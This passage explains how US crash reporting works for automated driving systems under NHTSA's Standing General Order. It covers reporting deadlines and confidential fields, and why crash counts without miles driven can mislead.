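Researchers who crash an ADS in a simulator decide for themselves whether to tell its developers and what to publish. For real crashes on public roads in the United States, however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires the manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order to file a report if the ADS was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes above a threshold for property damage go into a monthly report.

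The reporting duty applies regardless of who was at fault, so the totals include crashes in which another car ran into a stationary automated vehicle. The form has fields for the software version and a description of the crash, but companies can keep these confidential. When they do, outside testers lack the details they need to rebuild the crash in a simulator. The reports also omit the distance each fleet drove. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five in a million, although it files ten times as many reports.
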